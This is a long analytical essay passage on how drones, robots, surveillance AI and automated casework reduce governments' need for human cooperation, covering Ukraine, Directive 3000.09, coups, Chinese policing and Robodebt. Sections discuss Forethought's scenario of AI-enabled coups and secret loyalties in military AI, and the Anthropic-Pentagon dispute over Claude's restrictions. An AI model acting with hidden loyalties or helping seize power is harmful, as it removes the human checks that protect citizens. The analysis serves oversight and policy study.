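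That calculation understates the robots' value, because the trips they replace are among the most dangerous in the war. Drones watch the roads behind the front so closely that ordinary vehicles often can't use them. During the summer of 2026, one special operations unit, Artan, used robots to bring out 45 soldiers and deliver more than 41 tonnes of supplies, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026). The unit did not disclose how many robots it used or how many trips they made, so its losses and efficiency are unknown. But if its drivers had refused to make those trips, at least some of the supplies would still have arrived. This is evidence that the unit depends less on its drivers for this task.

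Ukraine's recruitment problem suggests that its army still depends heavily on human cooperation. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for 2 million people who had avoided the draft. An army that could easily replace soldiers with machines would have less reason to look for them. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) presents the robots as a way to keep soldiers away from work that machines can do, and the shortage of soldiers probably explains part of the robots' rapid growth. Such growth can therefore be a sign that an army still depends on people it can't recruit. The robots may even make people more willing to serve, since steering one from a shelter is safer than driving a truck past Russian drones.

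### The people behind one flight

Before an ordinary FPV attack on a Russian vehicle, factory workers assemble the drone, largely from imported parts, and officials sign the contract for it. Technicians in a brigade workshop test it, change radio frequencies that the Russians are jamming, and fit the battery and explosive. A driver or a ground robot takes it to a shelter a few kilometres from the front.

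Another crew finds the vehicle with a reconnaissance drone. Officers at a command post watch the footage, decide whether the vehicle is worth a drone, and give the order. A pilot flies the FPV drone while a colleague looks after the antennas and prepares the next drone. The reconnaissance crew films the result, and somebody submits the video for points.

Perhaps 20 people contribute to this attack, but their refusals would have very different effects. If the factory workers walked out, troops at the front could use existing stocks for a while, but if the pilots refused, the attack would stop at once, and training good replacements takes weeks or months. The armies seem to regard crews as the scarce part. According to UA.News, the ministry buys medium-range drones partly to destroy enemy drone crews, and Russia has a unit, Rubikon, that hunts Ukrainian pilots.

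Large military drones need far more people. According to US Air Force figures reported by the *Los Angeles Times* in 2011, it took 168 people to keep one Predator, an armed surveillance drone, in the air for 24 hours. The usual figure for its larger successor, the Reaper, was about 180. Only a pilot and a sensor operator flew the aircraft at any moment, but they worked in shifts, and other crews handled take-off and landing near the war zone. Most of the others repaired aircraft or studied the video. Philip Breedlove, then the Air Force's second most senior general, called staffing unmanned aircraft its biggest manpower problem.

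According to the same newspaper report, an F-16, a piloted fighter, needed fewer than 100 people per mission. The Predator needed 168, but they kept it in the air all day, which is seven people for each hour of daily flying. If an F-16 mission lasts four hours, 100 people come to 25 per hour. The drone needs more people per patrol but fewer per hour because it can fly patrols that were impractically long with a pilot on board. The Air Force used the labor it saved per hour to watch more places for longer, which required hiring more people.

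American military plans call for more autonomous machines, which select and carry out actions without a person directing each one, and also for more human specialists. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Army guidance issued a day later called for autonomous combat vehicles and supply boats by the 2028 financial year, and for larger career fields in robotics. The command is still a proposal, although *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners received deadlines at the end of November.

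### Measures that would say more

Three measures would suit the refusal test better than the number of drones: how many people each mission needs, what share of missions run without a pilot, and how many people must agree before a machine uses force. No army seems to publish any of them regularly, so for now they can only be applied to individual examples.

Some drones already lock onto a target and guide themselves over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. The analyst Kateryna Bondar reported in March 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The table applies the midpoint of each range to a hypothetical team. The last column describes a machine that a single officer can launch and that needs only an order to search an area.

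| Invented drone team | Piloted throughout | Guides itself at the end | Autonomous after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the team | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Flights per day | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hits per day | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| People per daily flight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| People per daily hit | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Flights without a pilot | 0% | 0% or 100% | 100% |
| People who must agree to a strike | 2 | 2 | 1 |
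| Days needed to replace the team | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| Hits lost if the team refuses | 180 | 450 | 15 |

When the drone can finish the attack by itself, the army depends more on the team, even though the number of people needed per hit falls by four-fifths. If the team refused, the army would lose two and a half times as many hits as before. With full autonomy the loss falls to 15 hits, mainly because almost anyone can launch the drone. These results depend on made-up replacement times, but it seems plausible that partial automation makes skilled people more productive before it makes them unnecessary.

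The share of flights without a pilot is a worse measure than it looks. In the middle column, a person flew the drone for ten kilometres and software flew it for the last few hundred metres, so the share could accurately be reported as either 0% or 100%. It would be better to count the missions that could still succeed if nobody touched the controls after launch.

The number of people who must agree is the most useful measure in the table, and it bears directly on whether soldiers can stop an illegal order. Suppose each person involved has a one in ten chance of refusing, independently of the others, and a single refusal stops the attack. The attack then goes ahead 81% of the time if two people are needed, but only 1.5% of the time if 40 are. The second figure is much too low, because real soldiers influence each other and a commander can send away anyone who objects. But it is also easier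 for a commander to pick two people he trusts than 40.

Counting signatures could mislead, because some human review is nominal, meaning the person who signs off lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. An officer who approves 300 targets an hour on the advice of software is one example. The count should include only people who could refuse.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on these questions is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, and then letting the machine find the targets itself. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, although news reports often describe it as requiring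 a "human in the loop".

The directive does control which weapons the department builds. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, have to approve it. Before troops receive it, the vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary have to approve it. These four people approve a type of weapon, which may then exist in thousands of copies, and have no part in any particular attack.

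The directive doesn't require this senior review for weapons that only engage targets a human has selected, or for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. It doesn't cover cyber operations or unarmed machines at all. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as part of a weapon. Otherwise, the most important decision, the choice of target, can move from the drone to a computer that the rules barely cover.

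The January 2023 text still seems to be the current one. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update it, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous revision, is less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He may be right, but reliability doesn't help with the problem here, because a weapon that reliably obeys an illegal order is worse than one that breaks down.

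According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the memorandum includes an instruction that autonomous weapons should respect the chain of command, which in the United States ends with the president. Unless the new directive specifies whether the law or the president takes precedence, it will not resolve the conflict in Forethought's coup scenario.

Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects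 are too few to generalize from, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### How much of an army a coup needs

Machines do only a small part of most armies' work, but that may be little reassurance. As Forethought points out, a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. History supports both parts of this claim, and the condition about other forces is important.

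In 1969 about 70 Libyans, mostly young officers, overthrew their king while he was abroad. In Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the general staff counted 8,651 soldiers on the plotters' side, about 1.5% of the armed forces. They had jets, helicopters and tanks but lost within a day. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, which gave them formal control of nearly all the country's forces, but they gave up after three days.

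Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that success depends more on what everyone else expects to happen than on the number of soldiers on the streets. Most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid a civil war, so they join whichever side they expect others to join. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable, often by seizing the broadcaster early. In Singh's data, coups led by top commanders succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and those from the lower ranks less than a third.

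If Singh is right, robots would help a plotter in some ways. He would need to recruit fewer people who might betray him, and his own units would not waver. Officers elsewhere might give up sooner if they knew this. But officers stand aside partly because they don't want to kill fellow soldiers, and they would not be reluctant to shoot at robots. Ukraine's 28 machines also lost to enemy drones, and the loyal part of a modern army would have drones of its own.

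The streets of a capital are also a difficult place for autonomous weapons. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that such weapons may work at sea or high in the air, but that close combat among civilians requires judgement computers lack. His main example is his own mistake as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan in 2009, when he authorised fire at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. The example is odd support for relying on people, because he made the mistake despite having good information and excellent soldiers, though he does say that AI might have helped him as an adviser. His argument is also weaker for a coup, because a plotter might not care much whether his robots can tell civilians from gunmen.

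A low national share of robots is poor evidence of safety, but a small robot force is not necessarily a threat. It is more useful to compare the armed robots that one person could direct near the capital with the forces that could reach them within hours without that person's consent. By this measure, 500 robots at the presidential palace should cause more alarm than 50,000 on a distant front. Forethought recommends a limit of this kind, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Such a limit would be hard to monitor because armies keep the size and location of these forces secret.

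### When the supplier refuses

Replacing soldiers with software may give someone outside the army, such as the software's developer, the power to refuse. The clearest case so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

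Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Its dispute with the Pentagon escalated after the company raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Defence officials, used to worrying about whether soldiers would obey, now worried about the company too, and asked whether they could rely on Claude to work as expected during operations.

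In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes the litigation that followed. The government had acted under two statutes. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, overturned the designation made under one of them, which requires an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system. She found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the government's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

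On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the ban under the other statute by two votes to one. That law covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives didn't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions.

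For the refusal test, the 180-day deadline roughly indicates the replacement time. The department thought it could remove Claude in about six months and was willing to try, so its dependence was real but bearable, though the removal might have taken more or less time than planned. It also had alternatives, since in 2025 the Pentagon had given Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with the same $200 million ceiling. Anthropic could afford to lose the money. The full $200 million, even if paid in one year, would have been less than 5% of its 2025 revenue. The ban on contractors was a more serious threat because it reached customers who paid Anthropic for other things.

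Each soldier decides separately whether to refuse an order, when he can see the order and the people in front of him. When armed forces use an AI model, a few executives at its supplier choose its restrictions months in advance, and every copy applies them. Those restrictions could stop an illegal order more thoroughly than a handful of reluctant soldiers could, but the government needs to win over, replace or coerce only a few people to remove them.

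The administration has been trying to close this gap. The June memorandum calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal's summary. It also directs officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The sensible case for this is that a company should not be able to switch off a missile defence system during a commercial dispute, and that voters did not elect Anthropic's directors. But if the clauses work, suppliers would lose the ability to refuse just as their software takes over work from people who could have refused.

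Forethought recommends that suppliers write rules against coups into their terms, and that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. Having several providers makes it harder for one company to hide a secret loyalty across the whole force, but it also undermines the first recommendation, because the government can drop whichever company insists on the rules.

### How the figures can mislead

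Counting disposable drones is the simplest way to exaggerate the size of an unmanned force. An FPV drone usually destroys itself on its first successful flight, so counting it beside a tank or a Reaper is like counting shells as guns. A government can truthfully report millions of "unmanned systems" while it owns only a few weeks' supply. Counting missions would be better, but it can also mislead. Under Ukraine's e-points system, a unit that splits one heavy load into two trips records two missions. Brave1's checks can confirm that both trips took place, but probably not that both were necessary.

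Armies also count each other's machines. Ukraine's drones struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots between January and mid-September 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). The ministry has an interest in reporting many hits, and several hits on one robot could inflate the total. Still, an enemy's count helps guard against an army exaggerating its own fleet, because the two sides rarely want to mislead in the same way.

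Claims of autonomy need particular care. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely mix up semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Some of this is confusion, but manufacturers can charge more for "autonomous" products, and a government may want its enemies to believe that it has them. A government that expects protests may instead stress that a human is always in control. A fair test of whether a weapon needs a pilot is to cut its radio link during a trial and see whether it still finds a target.

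Secret programmes are harder to deal with because they lead observers to miss real signs rather than raise false alarms. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An outsider therefore can't tell whether the four senior officials have approved many autonomous weapons, a few or none. A bill before Congress in 2026 would make the department report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its safety tests with lawmakers. The public still wouldn't learn how many machines there are or who commands them, but members of Congress would have some information on which to base questions.

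## Automated policing in China and the United States

Governments use police much more often than soldiers to make people comply, and machines now do almost all of some parts of police work but very little of others. The work has four stages: watching people, identifying those of interest, deciding what to do about them, and physically enforcing the decision. A large force divides these stages among patrols, analysts, commanders and arrest teams, any of whom could refuse.

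Cameras now do much of the watching that once required people in the street, and software does much of the identifying. Chinese police use software to match faces against their databases, and American police use licence-plate readers. Policing Project's *How Policing Agencies Use AI* describes a feature called convoy analysis, which finds vehicles that travel together. An officer can enter one plate number and get a list of the driver's possible associates.

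Machines make more of the decisions when less is at stake. A speed camera can lead to a fine with hardly any human thought, but for arrests the software mostly supplies names. In Moscow, police used a system called Sfera to identify people who had joined anti-government protests and arrested them before the next protest, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, a summary of the paper *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). Officers still had to detain these people themselves, and physical enforcement remains almost entirely human everywhere. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remotely operated robot, a case that is still well known because so few others resemble it.

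### What watching used to cost

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed a great many people to watch and identify others. By the end of the 1980s it had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants in a country of roughly 16.4 million, or about one employee or informant for every 59 people.

These people were also a weakness. Officers had to recruit the informants, meet them and write up what they said, and an informant could lie or stop reporting. Someone had to listen to every tapped telephone. Software can now transcribe the calls and search the transcripts, so a modern Stasi could probably do this part of its work with a small fraction of the staff. But the government fell in 1989 partly because its security forces would not fight the crowds, not because the Stasi lacked information.

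### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government to control its population comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. For unrest they used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, which had 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Protests were the smallest of the three groups. ("Threats" includes threatening a boycott, so the category is milder than it sounds.)

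They then compared prefectures, which usually consist of a city and the countryside around it. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest, and only slightly more just before it. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The effect looks modest in ordinary units. Unrest is so concentrated in a few places that one standard deviation is about 18 events a quarter, against an average of 2.4, and police responded to an increase of that size with roughly 0.7 of an extra contract.

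Showing that the AI reduced unrest was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead predicted unrest from the weather, which local police can't affect. An algorithm chose from 18 weather measures the combinations that best predicted unrest in a prefecture, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. If the same weather brings less unrest to places where police own more AI, the AI is a plausible reason.

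Their main estimate, with everything measured in standard deviations, is:

extra unrest from unrest-prone weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI above the average

The weather's effect on unrest is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a standard deviation more. Surveillance cameras without the AI made no detectable difference to this effect, but cameras and AI together cut it by half or more. This suggests that cameras did little for the police until software could also identify the people they recorded.

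Although the weather may be random, the amount of AI each prefecture had bought was not, so Beraja and colleagues looked for other explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no such effect, and neither did past unrest or local leaders' chances of promotion. Allowing for police hiring barely changed the result. These checks are reassuring, but doubts remain. The simplest version of the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is a low bar. In the paper's appendix, AI reduces the weather's effect on protests by about a third but does not clearly reduce its effect on public demands. Prefectures with a lot of both cameras and AI also had more unrest than others in average weather, presumably because police buy both where trouble is common, which is the problem that using the weather was meant to remove.

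News reports could also be a poor measure of unrest if the government suppresses them. *AI-tocracy* argues that Chinese censors generally don't suppress reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia give similar totals. So AI probably reduced unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the data end in 2020, before most of the recent progress in AI.

The paper covers police numbers in less detail, though its findings on them matter more for dependence on human cooperation. The average prefecture hired about 59 police a year. One standard deviation more AI was associated with about six fewer recruits the following year, a fall of a tenth, and with a rise of nearly five percentage points in the share of recruits going into desk jobs. The evidence for the fall in hiring is statistically weak, and the true change could be zero. The figures also cover only new recruits,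 so a force could hire fewer people and still grow. If the pattern is real, police forces were replacing some patrol officers with analysts who understand the system. Like the technicians in the parcel company, those analysts may be harder to replace.

The study does not test what would happen if the police refused to act. Facial recognition deters protesters partly because they expect an officer to come to the door, and people would presumably notice if officers stopped coming. Within two years of a contract that followed unrest, suppliers of the technology had produced about 49% more software, and they became three times as likely to start exporting.

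### China still hires people to watch

Later research suggests that AI has not replaced China's human informants. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on organisation and labour, supplemented by technology. He estimates from local government disclosures that informants make up between about 0.7% and 1.1% of the population, compared with 1.2% for the Stasi's informants in East Germany. The two governments may have defined informants differently, but a country that had automated its surveillance would probably have a much lower share.

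Xinjiang, where the government has detained Uyghurs and other minorities in large numbers, is the most extreme case. Police documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which published them in 2019, show that a data system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. They locked up two-thirds of the people flagged so quickly that they probably reviewed many of the cases in name only.

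But someone had to find, question and guard all these people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertised security jobs in Xinjiang in the year to summer 2017, many of them for assistant police at small neighbourhood stations. Chinese police were also hiring on a huge scale in the place where they relied most on software to pick suspects. *AI-tocracy* captures little of this, since its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, and Xinjiang's provincial government signed almost 40% of the region's contracts.

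In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that Chinese county governments that introduced digital surveillance spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Kulveit and colleagues would predict the fall in public goods, because a government that can pick out its opponents has less reason to keep everyone else content. The rise in security spending suggests that local governments still needed police to deal with the opponents they found.

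### Drones sent to emergency calls

American police departments publish unusually good records of their drone use, partly to reassure residents who dislike being filmed. In a "drone as first responder" programme, the police keep drones on rooftops and fly one to an emergency call, often before a patrol car has set off. Specialised operators control the drones from a command centre. *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, an American testing centre for police technology, describes automatic launching as the next step.

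Chula Vista in California started the first programme in 2018, and its drones have since gone to more than 20,000 calls, according to NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*. Los Angeles flew 3,000 missions in a six-month pilot and approved a $3.9 million expansion in February 2026.

Somebody in Fairfax County, Virginia, reported a man with a bow and arrow near a shopping mall. Police dispatched several officers, but a drone arrived first, after 57 seconds, and its video showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at passing cars. The police chief told WTOP's *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026) that his department could then downgrade its response. The drone made the call less dangerous for everyone, but it couldn't physically intervene.

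The most careful evaluation is in Montgomery County, Maryland, where the criminologist Scott Mourtgos, a former police officer, ran what he believes is the first randomised trial of drones as first responders. University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* gives the first results, which cover December 2025 to April 2026. Over 652 deployments, drones typically arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, and patrol officers arrived after 12.3 minutes. In 19.5% of deployments, the drone pilot decided that nobody needed to go in person.

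That is about 127 calls in five months, or fewer than one a day. If each would have taken two officers half an hour, the drones saved 127 hours of patrol time, or roughly three weeks' work for one officer. Keeping one pilot on duty for eight hours a day over the same period would take about 1,200 hours, and the rules at the time also required someone on the roof to keep the drone in sight. On these assumptions the programme used far more labour than it saved on those calls, although the faster response may well justify it. Mourtgos also found that response times improved on calls without a drone, which he takes as a sign of lighter workloads. Avoiding one trip a day could hardly have that effect, so either drones also save time on calls that officers do attend, as in Fairfax, or the improvement has another cause. A second study, in a large city, is meant to measure workload directly.

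These programmes do not seem to have reduced officer numbers. Montgomery County started its programme to cope with years of unfilled posts, and San Francisco, which also uses drones, was about 500 officers short, according to the drone maker Skydio. Police1, a trade publication, recommends using sworn officers or trained operators as pilots, so some staff move from patrol to piloting drones. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) describes a trial that San Francisco's police have designed, in which pilots flip a coin to decide whether a drone takes a low-priority call and the department compares waiting times and outcomes. The design is good if the pilots follow the coin flip, but even a clear success would only show that drones can close minor calls.

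### Other reasons why police numbers change

When a police department loses 50 officers and buys 20 drones, the officers probably left first, though it can look as if the department automated 50 jobs. As with company layoffs, later hiring for the same posts would show that the jobs had not been automated.

Purchases also depend on what funding is available. *Selling Safety* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group EFF, cites pages where suppliers such as Axon and Flock Safety help police to win grants. A city might buy a system because a federal programme would pay for it, then leave it unused once the grant ran out. Counts of agencies with drones don't measure how much each agency uses them either. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* cites an estimate that more than 1,500 American agencies used drones in 2020, but an agency with one drone for photographing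 car crashes counts as much as Chula Vista.

Automated detection can also create more work for police. Chicago used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to possible gunfire. The city's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts and found that officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in only 9% of them. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimated that responding to the alerts delayed officers' arrival at the most urgent emergency calls by almost two minutes.

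### Speed cameras and police slowdowns

Automated enforcement is much older than the current worry about AI. France installed its first automatic speed cameras in 2003 and now sends out more than 10 million speeding fines a year. Speed camera enforcement needs less human work than almost any other part of policing. The camera photographs the car, software reads the plate, and staff at a national centre in Rennes check the result.

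In the winter of 2018–19, yellow-vest protesters disabled about 60% of France's speed cameras, according to the interior minister. After fifteen years of automated fines, the government still needed large numbers of people to control crowds, and it deployed 89,000 police and gendarmes on one Saturday in December 2018.

Speed cameras weaken the effect of police refusing to write traffic tickets. After a gunman killed two New York officers in December 2014, many of their colleagues, already angry with the mayor, stopped writing tickets and making minor arrests. In the following week, traffic citations were 94% lower than a year earlier and arrests were 66% lower. The city's speed cameras near schools belonged to the transport department, so they did not depend on those officers. With enough cameras, the city could have kept fining drivers throughout the dispute.

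The slowdown also did less harm than its supporters might have hoped. The political scientists Christopher Sullivan and Zachary O'Keeffe found that reports of major crime fell by 3 to 6% during it, although people may have reported fewer crimes, and officers were still answering emergencies. Police can also be more selective about which work they withhold. *Political Power of Bureaucratic Agents* examines what followed New York's 2021 police budget cut and describes officers shirking after a cut in Minneapolis. Drones might make such a slowdown less effective, but only if their pilots don't take part.

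### Enforcement per officer, and who starts it

Two measures look better than counting cameras: the number of enforcement actions per officer and the share of those actions that a machine began. Both are easy to calculate, but they can be very misleading when minor and serious actions go into the same total. The following example is a town with 100 officers that first installs speed cameras and later adds facial recognition.

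| Invented town, per year | Patrols only | With speed cameras | With facial recognition too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | 10,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Arrests | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Actions per officer | 120 | 920 | 930 |
| Share of actions begun by a machine | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| Share of arrests begun by a machine | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Arrests lost if officers refuse for a year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

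The speed cameras increase actions per officer almost eightfold, and machines now start nearly every action, but a police walkout would stop exactly as many arrests as before. Facial recognition barely changes the number of actions per officer or the share started by machines, because it adds only 1,000 arrests, compared with 90,000 fines. But it changes police work a great deal, and a walkout would then stop 50% more arrests.

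So arrests need a separate count, and it is useful to know what share of them began with a machine flagging the suspect. For arrests made from Xinjiang's list, that share would be very high. A high share means that the police rely less on patrols and informants to find suspects, but it doesn't show whether they could do without the officers who detain them. The useful measure of that is the share of arrests, dispersals and evictions that happen without an officer present, which is currently close to zero. It would stay there until something like an armed robot came into ordinary police use, so a rise would be a late but fairly clear warning.

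Neither measure accounts for deterrence. If people stay at home because they expect a camera to recognise them, the police make fewer arrests and appear less productive, even though the government has more control.

### Vendors, secrecy and auxiliaries

Drone makers tend to report higher shares of calls handled without sending an officer than other sources do. The share was 10% in Los Angeles, by NationGraph's account, and 19.5% in the Montgomery County trial. *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), by the police drone maker Brinc, gives totals for Schenectady, New York, that work out to 33%. Skydio's *Drone as First Responder in action* claims 41% for Lakewood, Colorado. All of these could be accurate. A department that sends its drones to parking complaints will close more calls this way than one that sends them to armed robberies, and a company can choose which customers to write about.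 Some of the calls would not have had an officer anyway. An official told GovTech about calls when a drone was free but no officer was, and in those cases the drone adds a service without saving an officer a trip.

Drone response times depend on when timing starts. WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024) reported that Montgomery County's dashboard showed drones arriving in just over a minute on average, while the trial measured 4.6 minutes from the call. The dashboard probably counts from take-off. NationGraph compares the county's 64 seconds with a national average of about seven minutes for a patrol car, which makes the drone look more than six times as fast. In the trial, which timed both from the call, the drone was less than three times as fast.

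Chinese figures are harder to check because few people outside the government can see the systems. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes a city where facial-recognition suppliers had to give technical details to the authorities, but civil society had little opportunity to examine or challenge the system. Economists can count published purchasing contracts, but these don't show whether police used the products, and the government could stop publishing them if it disliked the attention.

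Police forces, like companies, can reduce their official headcount without needing fewer people by outsourcing work, for instance to a contractor's civilian drone pilots. Chinese forces employ large numbers of auxiliaries, who work on contracts for lower pay and without full police powers. If a city hires 500 auxiliaries and 50 fewer officers, official police numbers fall even though more people than before are doing the work. That fall would not be a sign of automation, but the police may still lose leverage, because auxiliaries are easier to dismiss and quicker to replace than officers.

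## Automated casework in public offices

Most government decisions about individuals arrive as a letter saying that a benefit will stop, a visa application has failed or a tax bill is due. Until recently an official usually considered the case before the letter went out, and officials don't always do what their superiors want. In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. In the same months Mark Felt, the FBI's second most senior official, was leaking details of the Watergate investigation to the *Washington Post*.

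Junior officials can resist quietly by leaving a file at the bottom of the pile, accepting a thin excuse or finding an exception in the rules. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that such choices add up to the policy people actually experience, so policy is largely made "in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers", such as welfare officers and police. This discretion is an unreliable restraint on government. Lipsky saw these workers' routines mainly as ways of coping with uncertainty and too much work, and some officials use their discretion to be harsher than the law. But if a minister needs thousands of officials to do something they consider wrong, they will probably not carry out the order in full.

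### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers changed officials' discretion, with the Dutch student grants office among its examples. Officials there once decided almost everything about a grant. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. In the mid-1960s computers began storing files and printing decisions. Each automated step required information in a standard form, so the office had to write down rules that officials had previously applied intuitively.

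Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still deal with the public but mostly fill in the fields the software provides. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software makes nearly all the decisions. Discretion then belongs to the software's designers, who choose which data to trust and what happens when someone doesn't reply. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later extended the argument to organisations that use data science to decide where to intervene.

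The designers could refuse too, and one designer's refusal might hold up more decisions than a hundred clerks' would, but a minister has far fewer designers to persuade or replace. Designers also rarely meet anyone their rules affect, so they are less likely to learn that something has gone wrong. And a designer who misreads the law can get every file wrong, not just the files one clerk would handle.

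### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was an attempt to recover overpaid welfare benefits with as little human work as possible. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later investigated it and could compel officials to give evidence.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared recipients' declared income with tax records and treated any difference as a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details of each payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) confirms that a person had taken part in every investigation.

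Under Robodebt, a difference between the two records could become a debt without any such work. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the steps. Software found 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had been reviewing. The department wrote to the recipients, telling them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the tax office's figure, the software divided their earnings evenly across the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and recalculated their benefit for each fortnight.

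The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so this could create a debt where none was owed. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above A$100. Someone claims it while out of work for the first half of the year, then finds a job and stops claiming.

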